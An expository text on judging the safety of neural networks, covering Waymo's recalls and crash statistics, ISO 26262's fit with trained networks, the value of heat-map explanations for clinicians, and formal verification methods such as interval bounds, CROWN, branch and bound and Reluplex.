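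The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, whereas NHTSA had most of a year afterwards to collect reports, and the fleet was driving more miles. The incident rate did not fall to zero, but it could have fallen considerably and still produced more incidents in the longer period. To judge the repair, an investigator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. If the cars passed 2,995 independent encounters without a violation after the repair, the 3/*p* rule would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that situation.

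Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because the violations in the recall caused no collisions. A car can have a very low average crash rate and still repeat a dangerous mistake in an uncommon situation, because such situations make up so little of its driving. The average is good evidence about the risk per mile in ordinary use, but it does not show that the car will respond safely when a child steps out from behind a bus.

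### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Two other recalls in 2026 concerned equally uncommon situations. In one, Waymo's software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles and came after several reports of cars driving past ramp closures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In the other, according to NHTSA, a car on a faster road could slow down for standing water and then drive into it.

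Waymo immediately responded to both by changing where and when its cars could drive. It restricted freeway driving while it developed software to recognise and avoid construction zones, according to NHTSA. For floods, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps. The stated conditions in which a system is meant to work are called its operational design domain. Narrowing that domain is a quick way to reduce risk when nobody yet knows how to correct the software reliably, but it works only if the system can detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions.

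Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. Even a perfect score in the table would therefore not show how the cars handle a closed freeway.

### What other companies publish

Companies running driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how far the cars have driven. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot work out other companies' crash rates. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that might have warranted a police report. That would be about the human rate if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but only a quarter of the human rate if they had driven 40 million.

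Tesla has long published crash figures for its driver-assistance software, but a person supervises the software and is supposed to intervene when it makes a mistake. Because the figures measure the two together, they cannot show how often the software would crash alone. They also need the same corrections for road type and crash severity as Waymo's comparison.

One company's safety record does not show how safe another company's cars are. An Uber development vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to places where Waymo does not yet operate. They recommend that regulators require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to state whether a person was supervising.

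## Why opacity counts against a network, and whether explanations help

A test score or a crash record shows how often a system fails. Before approving the system, assessors also want to know why it fails, so they can judge whether a repair is complete and where else the fault might appear. They can usually find the cause in ordinary software by reading the code, but they cannot find it by reading a network's weights.

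### What an assessor loses

Suppose a car's network fails to detect a woman crossing the road under a large umbrella, and the car brakes too late. A hand-written pedestrian detector might contain a rule that a person has a visible head above the shoulders. A reviewer could have questioned that rule before the car left the factory, since people wear hoods and carry umbrellas. The network contains no explicit rule, and though it may have learned something similar in training, a reviewer who looks for it finds only millions of numbers.

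Safety engineers also trace a program's behaviour back to its requirements. The 800-foot limit in the landing-gear warning is there because the crew needs about a minute to act, and an engineer who wants to change the limit can see what depends on it. The network is required to detect pedestrians, and all its weights serve that requirement together, so nobody can say which of them, if any, deal with umbrellas.

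After the accident, investigators look for the cause. The training images may have included few umbrellas, the people who labelled the images may have overlooked pedestrians under them, or the network may have classified the round red umbrella as a road sign. Engineers can test such ideas by editing the image. If the network detects the woman after they paint the umbrella grey, the colour contributed to the miss. But engineers can only test causes that someone has already thought of.

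To repair the fault, the engineers would probably add a few thousand pictures of people with umbrellas and retrain the network. They could check the repair on new pictures of people with umbrellas, but they would also have to retest whether the network still detects everyone else.

Predicting the next failure is even harder. Once engineers discover that a programmer typed "or" instead of "and" in the landing-gear rule, they can list every situation in which the horn will sound when it shouldn't. After the umbrella accident, they can't tell whether the network would also miss a man carrying a mattress or a child behind a balloon, or whether it would miss nobody else.

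Large conventional programs are also hard to understand, and no single engineer knows all the code in a modern car. But people divided that code into parts with documented purposes, so an engineer can study one part at a time. A network's internal structure emerges during training, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that it can change arbitrarily when developers retrain on slightly different data. Even if engineers worked out what one group of units does, that explanation might not apply to the next version.

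### The clash with ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious, and recommends development techniques for each grade. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques meant for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a trained network. Some of the others, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range, apply unchanged because they ignore what is inside the unit. Engineers can also inject faults into a network by cutting connections or changing weights at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, engineers go through the code step by step, which achieves little when nobody can interpret the steps.

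The 40% figure overstates how much of the conflict is due to opacity. For example, one of the techniques that do not apply is a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes, which would be meaningless even for a network that people could read. Salay and colleagues found that the standard favours languages such as C and also suits other mature styles of programming poorly. They suggest stating each requirement in terms of its purpose. This would remove the accidental obstacles, but the rule about names is meant to help people understand the program, and a network still would not meet that purpose.

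Another conflict concerns the specification. Under the standard, engineers first describe completely what a component should do, then check each stage of the work against that description. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe "pedestrian" completely, because people seem to need examples as well as rules to understand such categories. They would therefore require conventional code wherever a full specification is possible and relax the specification requirement for perception, where machine learning may be the only option. Partial rules could still help. For example, a simple check could reject any supposed pedestrian over nine feet tall. This would prevent some needless braking but would not help with the woman under the umbrella.

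They also advise against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. If separate components handle perception and route planning, investigators can at least establish whether the car failed to detect the woman or detected her and responded wrongly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes further, adapting the standard's software part requirement by requirement and adding new requirements to fill gaps.

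*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with Swedish car and truck engineers, from companies that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. It similarly concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and that the industry would probably need new standards instead of amendments to the old one.

The participants asked whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure. The idea is attractive because the standard sets target rates for hardware failures but calls for developers to prevent software faults. But a network, like any program, does not wear out. Its failure rate depends on how often it receives images it gets wrong, and may be far higher on a rainy evening than on average. They also asked how the standard's requirement for complete test coverage could apply to a network,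 and neither MC/DC nor neuron coverage provides a good answer.

Aviation had the same debate a few years later. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with the usual way of developing machine learning, then sets out what a new standard would need. Borg and colleagues had advised car makers to learn from aerospace research in the early 2000s on neural networks for flight control.

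### How much of the reluctance has other causes

Engineers put robustness ahead of opacity. In 2017, Borg and colleagues asked 49 people working on safety-critical systems, mostly in cars and aerospace, to rate seven challenges. Robustness stood out, and 29 called it extremely important. They also considered transparency important, but less so. Twenty-nine respondents said their organisations regarded checking machine learning as particularly difficult, and only 10 said their organisations were well prepared for it. The survey was small, and none of the respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Those who knew more about it tended to rate transparency as more important, so its lower rating may partly reflect inexperience.

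More recent interviews show that opacity is closely tied to responsibility. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), 17 of 22 health professionals worried that AI could sound confident when it was wrong. A consultant surgeon said that when a junior doctor makes a mistake, a senior can usually detect it from a missed examination or "the uncertainty in their voice". A wrong answer from an AI may carry no such sign, and a junior doctor may not dare to question it. Interviewees also raised questions about accountability and whether hospitals' systems were ready.

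*Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) reports interviews with ten requirements engineers in regulated industries about AI tools that help draft design documents. Three of the engineers had stopped using such tools, including two who worked on embedded systems for cars. The interviews suggest that some engineers want explanations even when a person checks the tool's output, but these tools are very different from a network that controls a vehicle.

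The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* lists more practical obstacles. Companies often cannot tell whether an AI design tool will pay for itself, because few standard comparisons with older methods exist, and the tools fit poorly with engineers' existing software. For aircraft, it is also unclear who signs off on a design from a black box. A better explanation might make an engineer more willing to sign, but it would not settle who is liable if the design fails.

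None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. Opacity does not always prevent adoption, since Waymo's passengers and Swedish radiologists already rely on networks whose workings nobody can interpret. How much it matters seems to depend on what other evidence is available.

### Whether evidence of benefit can replace understanding

Some argue that medicine should accept opaque networks because doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Trials showed that these drugs help. Convincing theories have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and much surrounding tissue because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that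 less drastic surgery worked as well. On this view, a hospital should carefully test whether a network improves on current practice. If it chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, it will miss some diagnoses that the network would have made.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that there is usually no need to choose between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model is one whose form people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules. Rudin argues that these models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. In one of her projects, which predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on fixed data varied by at most 1%. Reading the models led to much larger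 gains, because it exposed mistakes in the data that her team could then correct.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says that this rule would rarely, if ever, allow black boxes in such decisions. The rule may be impossible to satisfy literally, since nobody can try every interpretable model. A workable version would require a serious attempt to build an interpretable model.

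Both critics and defenders of opaque models cite a well-known pneumonia study. A neural network was the most accurate of several models at predicting which patients would die, but it rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept many of them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, it could have denied patients with asthma that treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. Defenders of opaque models reply that the network's predictions were right for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using them to decide whom to send home. A trial of that use could reveal the problem, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk, whereas someone reading the simpler model could see it beforehand.

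The comparison with drugs works well for the Swedish mammography trial. Nobody could explain why the network gave a particular mammogram a high score, but screening with it detected more cancers without more false alarms. A hospital with similar machines and radiologists has good reason to use that system. A network that has only been tested on old images is more like a drug that has not yet been through a trial. Unlike a drug, whose composition stays the same after approval, a network can respond differently to every image after a software update.

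Rudin's case is weaker for images than for tables of patient data. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. One such design classifies an image by comparing parts of it with training examples, so a radiologist can see which shadow in a training image the network matched to the new one. The radiologist still cannot see how the network calculates similarity, because it does so in ordinary opaque layers.

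In driving, the evidence that could substitute for understanding the network comes mostly after release. Waymo's crash record, for example, comes from cars already in service. Developers have nothing comparable to a large drug trial before release, and pedestrians, unlike trial participants, have not agreed to take part in a test. Understanding why the car acts as it does would be most valuable in rare situations, which barely affect the average crash rate.

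Rudin's rule would probably permit a network for detecting pedestrians, since hand-written programs are so much worse at it. A network for deciding whether to pass a stopped school bus would be harder to justify, because engineers can write the law down as a rule. Salay and colleagues recommend a similar division.

### How a heat map is made, and what it leaves out

Developers who need the accuracy of an opaque network can try to explain its decisions afterwards. For images, they usually use a saliency map, or heat map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the network's score for "pedestrian" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Training and adversarial attacks use the same calculation, but making the map leaves the weights and the image unchanged.

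The single ReLU unit from the earlier example, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2, shows how this can mislead. With inputs of 3 and 1, its "map" is 0.5 for the first input and −1 for the second, which correctly describes the effect of a small change in either. With inputs of 3 and 2, the unit outputs 0, and a very small change in either input would not alter that, so the map is 0 for both. A reader might conclude that neither input matters, although lowering the second from 2 to 1 would raise the output to 0.7.

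Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the effects along a path from a blank input to the real one. For inputs of 3 and 2, it gives the first input a contribution of +0.6 and the second −0.8. These add up to −0.2, the change in the unit's output from the blank input (0.2) to the real one (0). Other methods smooth the map by averaging over noisy copies of the image, or measure influence at a late layer of the network instead of at single pixels.

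People tend to judge these maps by whether they look sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that do not depend on appearance. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change a great deal. Second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It could memorise those labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

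The simple gradient map and Grad-CAM, which measures influence on the last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The signs of the values in its maps soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, so a person could easily have taken the map for a real explanation.

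Adebayo and colleagues found that some heat maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and has no training. A heat map that neatly traces a pedestrian may therefore show an assessor little more than the outlines in the picture.

A method's result can depend on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. The failures in the original tests still justify caution, but they do not prove that a method is useless for every task.

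Passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network. The map still doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted area. In Rudin's example, the map supporting "Siberian husky" for a photograph of a dog looks essentially the same as the map supporting "transverse flute". If a map highlights a patch over one lung on a chest X-ray, the network may have responded to the pneumonia, the edge of a rib or a slight blur there. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like will tend to assume it was the pneumonia.

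Investigators can still use these maps to decide what to examine. For the COVID-19 networks, the maps highlighted text on the X-rays, and researchers could then test its influence directly.

### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

Doctors who use an AI system need to follow its correct advice and reject its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how hard rejecting them can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

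| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that having a radiologist in charge is a weak safeguard if the radiologist tends to follow the machine's suggestions. Those suggestions were wrong much more often than a good product's would be, so the experiment does not measure how many mistakes radiologists make in practice.

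If explanations work as a safeguard, they should help most when the advice is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Each saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the researchers had biased the model, for example by making it rely on low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of what had influenced the model.

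| Help given | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Normal AI | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted the irrelevant areas, yet the clinicians who saw them recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have reversed more than half of the loss or none of it, but almost certainly not all of it.

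Smaller experiments also suggest that adding explanations to AI advice makes little difference. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI advice strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more likely than the others to change their prescriptions because of them. In a mammography pilot, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists often consulted the heat maps, many of them before looking at the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they still made the wrong diagnosis 72% of the time, and the groups with and without such aids did not differ significantly in their errors.

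*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect against wrong advice, and of these, two found that they helped and two that they did harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. An increase in trust therefore does not show that explanations make a model safer to use. Much of this research is also weak, since the median study had ten clinicians and the reviewers rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

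The better studies in the review are not much more encouraging. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not. Twenty-eight clinicians diagnosing breast cancer found more detailed explanations harder to understand and were less accurate with them. In the only one of these studies done during live care, 45 emergency doctors received accurate predictions with heat maps and did not change any of their diagnoses.

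Explanations can mislead even when they are accurate. An AI might highlight a real shadow on a scan but wrongly call it cancer, and the radiologist sees the shadow and takes it as confirmation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found this effect in an experiment that varied the quality of both the advice and the explanation. Correct explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, and poor explanations made them less likely to accept correct advice. Explanations helped only when their quality matched that of the advice, and a doctor cannot know beforehand whether it does.

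Explanations can help if they are designed well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The two successful safety studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used designs meant to make clinicians stop and think. One of these designs presented contrasting explanations, as opposing lawyers would. The format of a language model's explanation also matters. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues found in 2026 that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion, even though doctors use such lists every day.

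None of these experiments tested explanations as a tool for safety assessors. Unlike a doctor with a few minutes for one patient, an assessor has months, thousands of images and the correct answers. Even an unreliable heat map can still be useful to an assessor, who can check each suspicion with further tests. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often use explanations only internally, to find faults. In a driverless car, nobody has time to read an explanation before the car has to brake, so any benefit has to come from using explanations to find faults.

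### Explanations in an assessor's own terms

*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure, which can reveal a weakness before anything breaks. It proposes checking a model's explanations against known physics, such as conservation laws. This is promising for a network that predicts airflow over a wing, because engineers know the laws that govern airflow. It is less promising for a pedestrian detector. An inspector who finds a crack in a beam can calculate how much strength the beam has lost, but no comparable law links a patch on a heat map to the chance of missing a pedestrian.

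Another approach is to have the network use concepts that people use. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named features and then bases its answer on them. For the woman in the rain, it might output "legs visible", "head hidden" and "umbrella" before classifying her as a pedestrian or not. Engineers could then test each feature separately and find out whether the model had failed to detect the umbrella or had detected it and still given the wrong answer. They still could not see how the network recognises an umbrella. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test of concept-based explanations for pregnancy ultrasound with 46 clinicians and data from six hospitals. The clinicians found one type of explanation, which outlined the relevant structures, useful in 72.4% of cases. That figure is encouraging, but it does not measure whether the explanations revealed errors.

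### Explanations with a proof attached

A third line of research replaces the estimate in a heat map with a mathematical guarantee. The explanation is a set of pixels. As long as those pixels keep their exact values, the network's decision cannot change, even if every other pixel shifts by up to a chosen amount. The set of all pixels always meets this condition, so researchers look for a minimal set, which loses the guarantee if any pixel is removed.

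A decision can have more than one minimal set. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs. Fixing the first input alone guarantees the decision, and so does fixing the second and third together, though fixing only one of those two does not. An assessor who sees only the explanation made up of the second and third inputs might wrongly conclude that the first is unimportant.

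Finding such a set takes a lot of computation because pixels affect the score in combination. Suppose a score is 3 points above the threshold, and two pixels can each lower it by at most 2. Either pixel can vary safely alone, but varying both can bring the score below the threshold. Earlier methods therefore had to free pixels in sequence, checking at each step that the decision could not change. Boumazouza and colleagues, of Airbus, the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of many pixels and free them all at once if the limit is low enough.

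They compared their method with the leading earlier one, VeriX+, on small networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. For one digit network, VeriX+ fixed an average of 160 of the 784 pixels and took 57 seconds per image. Combining the two methods reduced this to 114 pixels and 34 seconds. For one traffic-sign network, the new method took 7 seconds instead of 185 and gave slightly smaller explanations. For the other, it was also faster, but its explanations were slightly larger. They also produced what they believe are the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, though theirs was small and sorted small photographs into ten categories.

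The guarantee is exact but limited. In the traffic-sign tests, the free pixels could shift by only 1% of their range, so the sign remained plainly visible even where every pixel was free. A free pixel may therefore be essential for recognising the sign. The proof shows only that small changes to the free pixels, in any combination, cannot alter the answer. Each explanation also applies to only one image, so the next image needs a new calculation.

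For the woman under the umbrella, such an explanation would list the pixels that keep the network's answer wrong. The engineers would still not know whether the colour, the shape or the hidden head caused the error, or whether the network would miss the man with the mattress. But the same kind of calculation can also address an assessor's question directly, without anyone having to understand the weights, by proving that no permitted change to an image will make the network miss a pedestrian it had detected.

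## How a property of a neural network is proved

To verify a network *f*, engineers choose a set of inputs *X* and a property *P* that the outputs must have. They then try to prove that *P*(*f*(*x*)) holds for every *x* in *X*, even if *X* contains infinitely many inputs.

Researchers most often study local robustness, the property that a network's decision stays the same for every input within a set distance of a given one. For a pedestrian detector, the property could be that the score stays above the detection threshold for every image in which no pixel value differs by more than 1 from a particular photograph of a woman crossing the road. Engineers can also state properties about physical quantities, such as "if the obstacle is less than 20 metres away, the braking command is at least 0.8".

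### Why opacity is no obstacle

Engineers know the value of every weight in a neural network, even if they cannot say what it is for. The network computes its output through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and ReLUs, and a computer can calculate limits on that output.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two small networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. In one, all the weights are 0, 1 or −1, and a reader can work out that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and a reader can't tell from them what it computes. Inputs of 3 and 2 give 3.049, and inputs of 4 and 9 give 9.026, so this network also seems to compute roughly the larger input.

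Arithmetic can establish how far the network's output can be from the larger input. As long as the same units stay active, the network is an ordinary weighted sum, so its largest error must occur at a corner of the region where that sum applies. Checking the corners for all inputs between 0 and 10 shows that the error is never more than 0.853. The worst case is 10 and 0, which gives 10.853. The calculation found this error without anyone having to interpret the weights, and the two sample outputs did not reveal it because both were within 0.05 of the right answer.

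Checking every corner is impossible for a large network, so verification methods look for cheaper ways to limit the output. A network with only two ReLUs is enough to compare them. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Suppose that *y* is the size of a steering correction, and engineers need to prove that it never exceeds a certain limit.

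### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works forwards through the network and keeps only the lowest and highest values that each unit could have. Since both inputs lie between −1 and 1, *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ both lie between −2 and 2. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2, and *y* is at most 4.

The same rule works for a layer of any size. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, the computer multiplies each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. To find the lowest possible value, it swaps the two limits. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

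The limit of 4 is correct but loose. The first ReLU can output 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, so they can't both output 2 at once. Interval bounds do not capture this because they treat the two units as independent. Each further layer makes the bounds looser, and in a deep network they can soon become too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds

Linear methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. To find an upper limit, they replace each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. If the number *z* going into a ReLU can range from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero), the tightest such line is *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*). In the example, *l* is −2 and *u* is 2, so the line is (*z* + 2)/2. It matches the ReLU at both ends of the range and is too high by 1 at *z* = 0.

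With both ReLUs replaced by their lines, the calculation becomes

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2)/2 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)/2 = *x*₁ + 2

The *x*₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds could not take into account. Since *x*₁ is at most 1, *y* is at most 3.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing the ReLUs one layer at a time, until it has bounded the output by a single weighted sum of the original inputs.

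To prove that a pedestrian's score stays above a threshold, engineers need a lower limit. The method can use any line α*z* with a slope α from 0 to 1, because these lines never rise above the ReLU. In the example, a slope of 1 for both units gives *y* ≥ 2*x*₁, which could be as low as −2. A slope of 0 gives *y* ≥ 0, which is the exact minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the limit, using the same kind of gradient calculation as training but without changing the weights. Every slope in the range gives a valid limit, so the result still holds if the adjustment stops early, though it may be looser.

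Some ReLUs need no approximation. If *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and *x*₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, neither *x*₁ + *x*₂ nor *x*₁ − *x*₂ can be negative. Both ReLUs then pass their inputs through unchanged, and *y* is exactly 2*x*₁. Researchers call a ReLU stable if it is always active or always inactive over the set of inputs being checked. A network usually has fewer unstable ReLUs over a smaller set, so robustness to tiny changes in an image is much easier to prove than robustness to large ones.

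For the full range of inputs, no choice of separate lines for the two ReLUs can bring the upper limit below 3. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) try to get a lower limit by constraining several units together. In the example, the two ReLUs can never add up to more than *x*₁ + 1, which gives *y* ≤ 2. Calculating joint limits for every unit in a network takes too much computation, so Shmuel and Katz do it only for a few units where they expect the most benefit. With this addition, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%.

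### Splitting the problem into cases

The more common remedy is branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts until the limits on each part are tight enough. To prove that *y* is at most 2.5, a verifier might first split the problem by the sign of *x*₁ + *x*₂.

Where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is negative or zero, the first ReLU outputs 0. The line for the second ReLU gives *y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2)/2, which is at most 2, so this part is finished. Where *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive, the first ReLU outputs exactly *x*₁ + *x*₂, but the line for the second still allows *y* to reach 3. The verifier therefore splits this part again, on the sign of *x*₁ − *x*₂. Where *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative or zero, *y* equals *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at most 2. Where it is positive, *y* equals 2*x*₁, which is also at most 2.

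Since *y* is at most 2 in every part, it can never exceed 2.5. Its maximum is exactly 2, because *y* equals 2 whenever *x*₁ is 1.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive, but the verifier needed only three parts because it finished one of them early. Savings like this can make a proof feasible in a larger network, where 30 unstable units already have about a billion combinations. Tools try to split first on the units that loosen the limits most. A verifier called NeuralSAT also records combinations it has found to be impossible, so that it can skip every later part that contains them.

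A verifier can split the range of an input instead. If it cuts the range of *x*₁ at 0 and at 0.5, linear bounds give limits of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.4 for the three parts, which again proves that *y* is at most 2.5. This works well for networks with a few inputs. But for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, halving the range of every value would create 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ parts.

### Proved, disproved or unknown

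*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines the two most important qualities of a verification method, soundness and completeness. A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every property it rejects is false.

Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. If the bound they give is too high, the answer is "unknown", which means that either the property is false or the approximation is too rough to prove it. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if it has enough time, because it can split on every unit if necessary, which removes all approximation. In practice, verifiers have a time limit, and a complete method that reaches it may also fail to determine whether the property is true.

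If a property is false, a complete method finds a counterexample, an input in the set that violates the property. For the claim that *y* is at most 1.5, the inputs 1 and 0 are a counterexample because they give *y* = 2. Anyone can confirm this by running the network once on those inputs.

| Method | Upper limit on *y* | Is *y* at most 3? | Is *y* at most 2.5? | Is *y* at most 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
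| Interval bounds | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds | 3 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound | 2 | proved | proved | counterexample |

Many tools first search quickly for a counterexample, often with projected gradient descent, an attack researchers also use to create adversarial examples. If they find none, they try to prove the property.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

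Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early complete method for ReLU networks. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any values can meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions at once. To prove that *y* is at most 2.5, it searches for an input that makes *y* greater than 2.5. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

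The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear conditions. It first treats each ReLU's input and output as unrelated and finds values that meet all the other conditions. In the example, it might set both inputs to 0 and both ReLU outputs to 1.3, for a total of 2.6. These values break the ReLU rule, because ReLU(0) is 0.

Reluplex then tries to repair one ReLU at a time by changing either its input or its output. Raising both ReLUs' inputs to 1.3 would require *x*₁ to be 1.3, which is outside its range. Lowering one output to 0 leaves a total of at most 2, which is too small. If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, the algorithm splits the problem into an active and an inactive case. It can often settle a question without splitting on most of the ReLUs, which makes it far faster than trying every combination.

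Mixed-integer programming reaches the same answers in a different way. It is a general technique for finding the best value of a quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch *s* that is either 0 or 1. For a ReLU in the example, with *z* going in and *a* coming out, the conditions are

*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *z*, *a* ≤ 2*s*, *a* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *s*)

When *s* is 1, these conditions force *a* to equal *z*, and when *s* is 0, they force *a* to be 0. A general-purpose solver can then find the largest possible sum of the two outputs, which is 2. Such solvers start by allowing the switches to take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. The highest possible value of *a* is then (*z* + 2)/2, the same line as in the linear method. The solver then branches on the switches, so this method is also a form of branch and bound.

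### Why some networks are so hard to verify

The paper that introduced Reluplex also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. More precisely, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A given counterexample is easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

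The proof shows that a verifier for ReLU networks could also solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. To turn the puzzle into a network, let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, *t* = A + (1 − B) + C counts how many of its three parts are true. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *t*) is then 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true.

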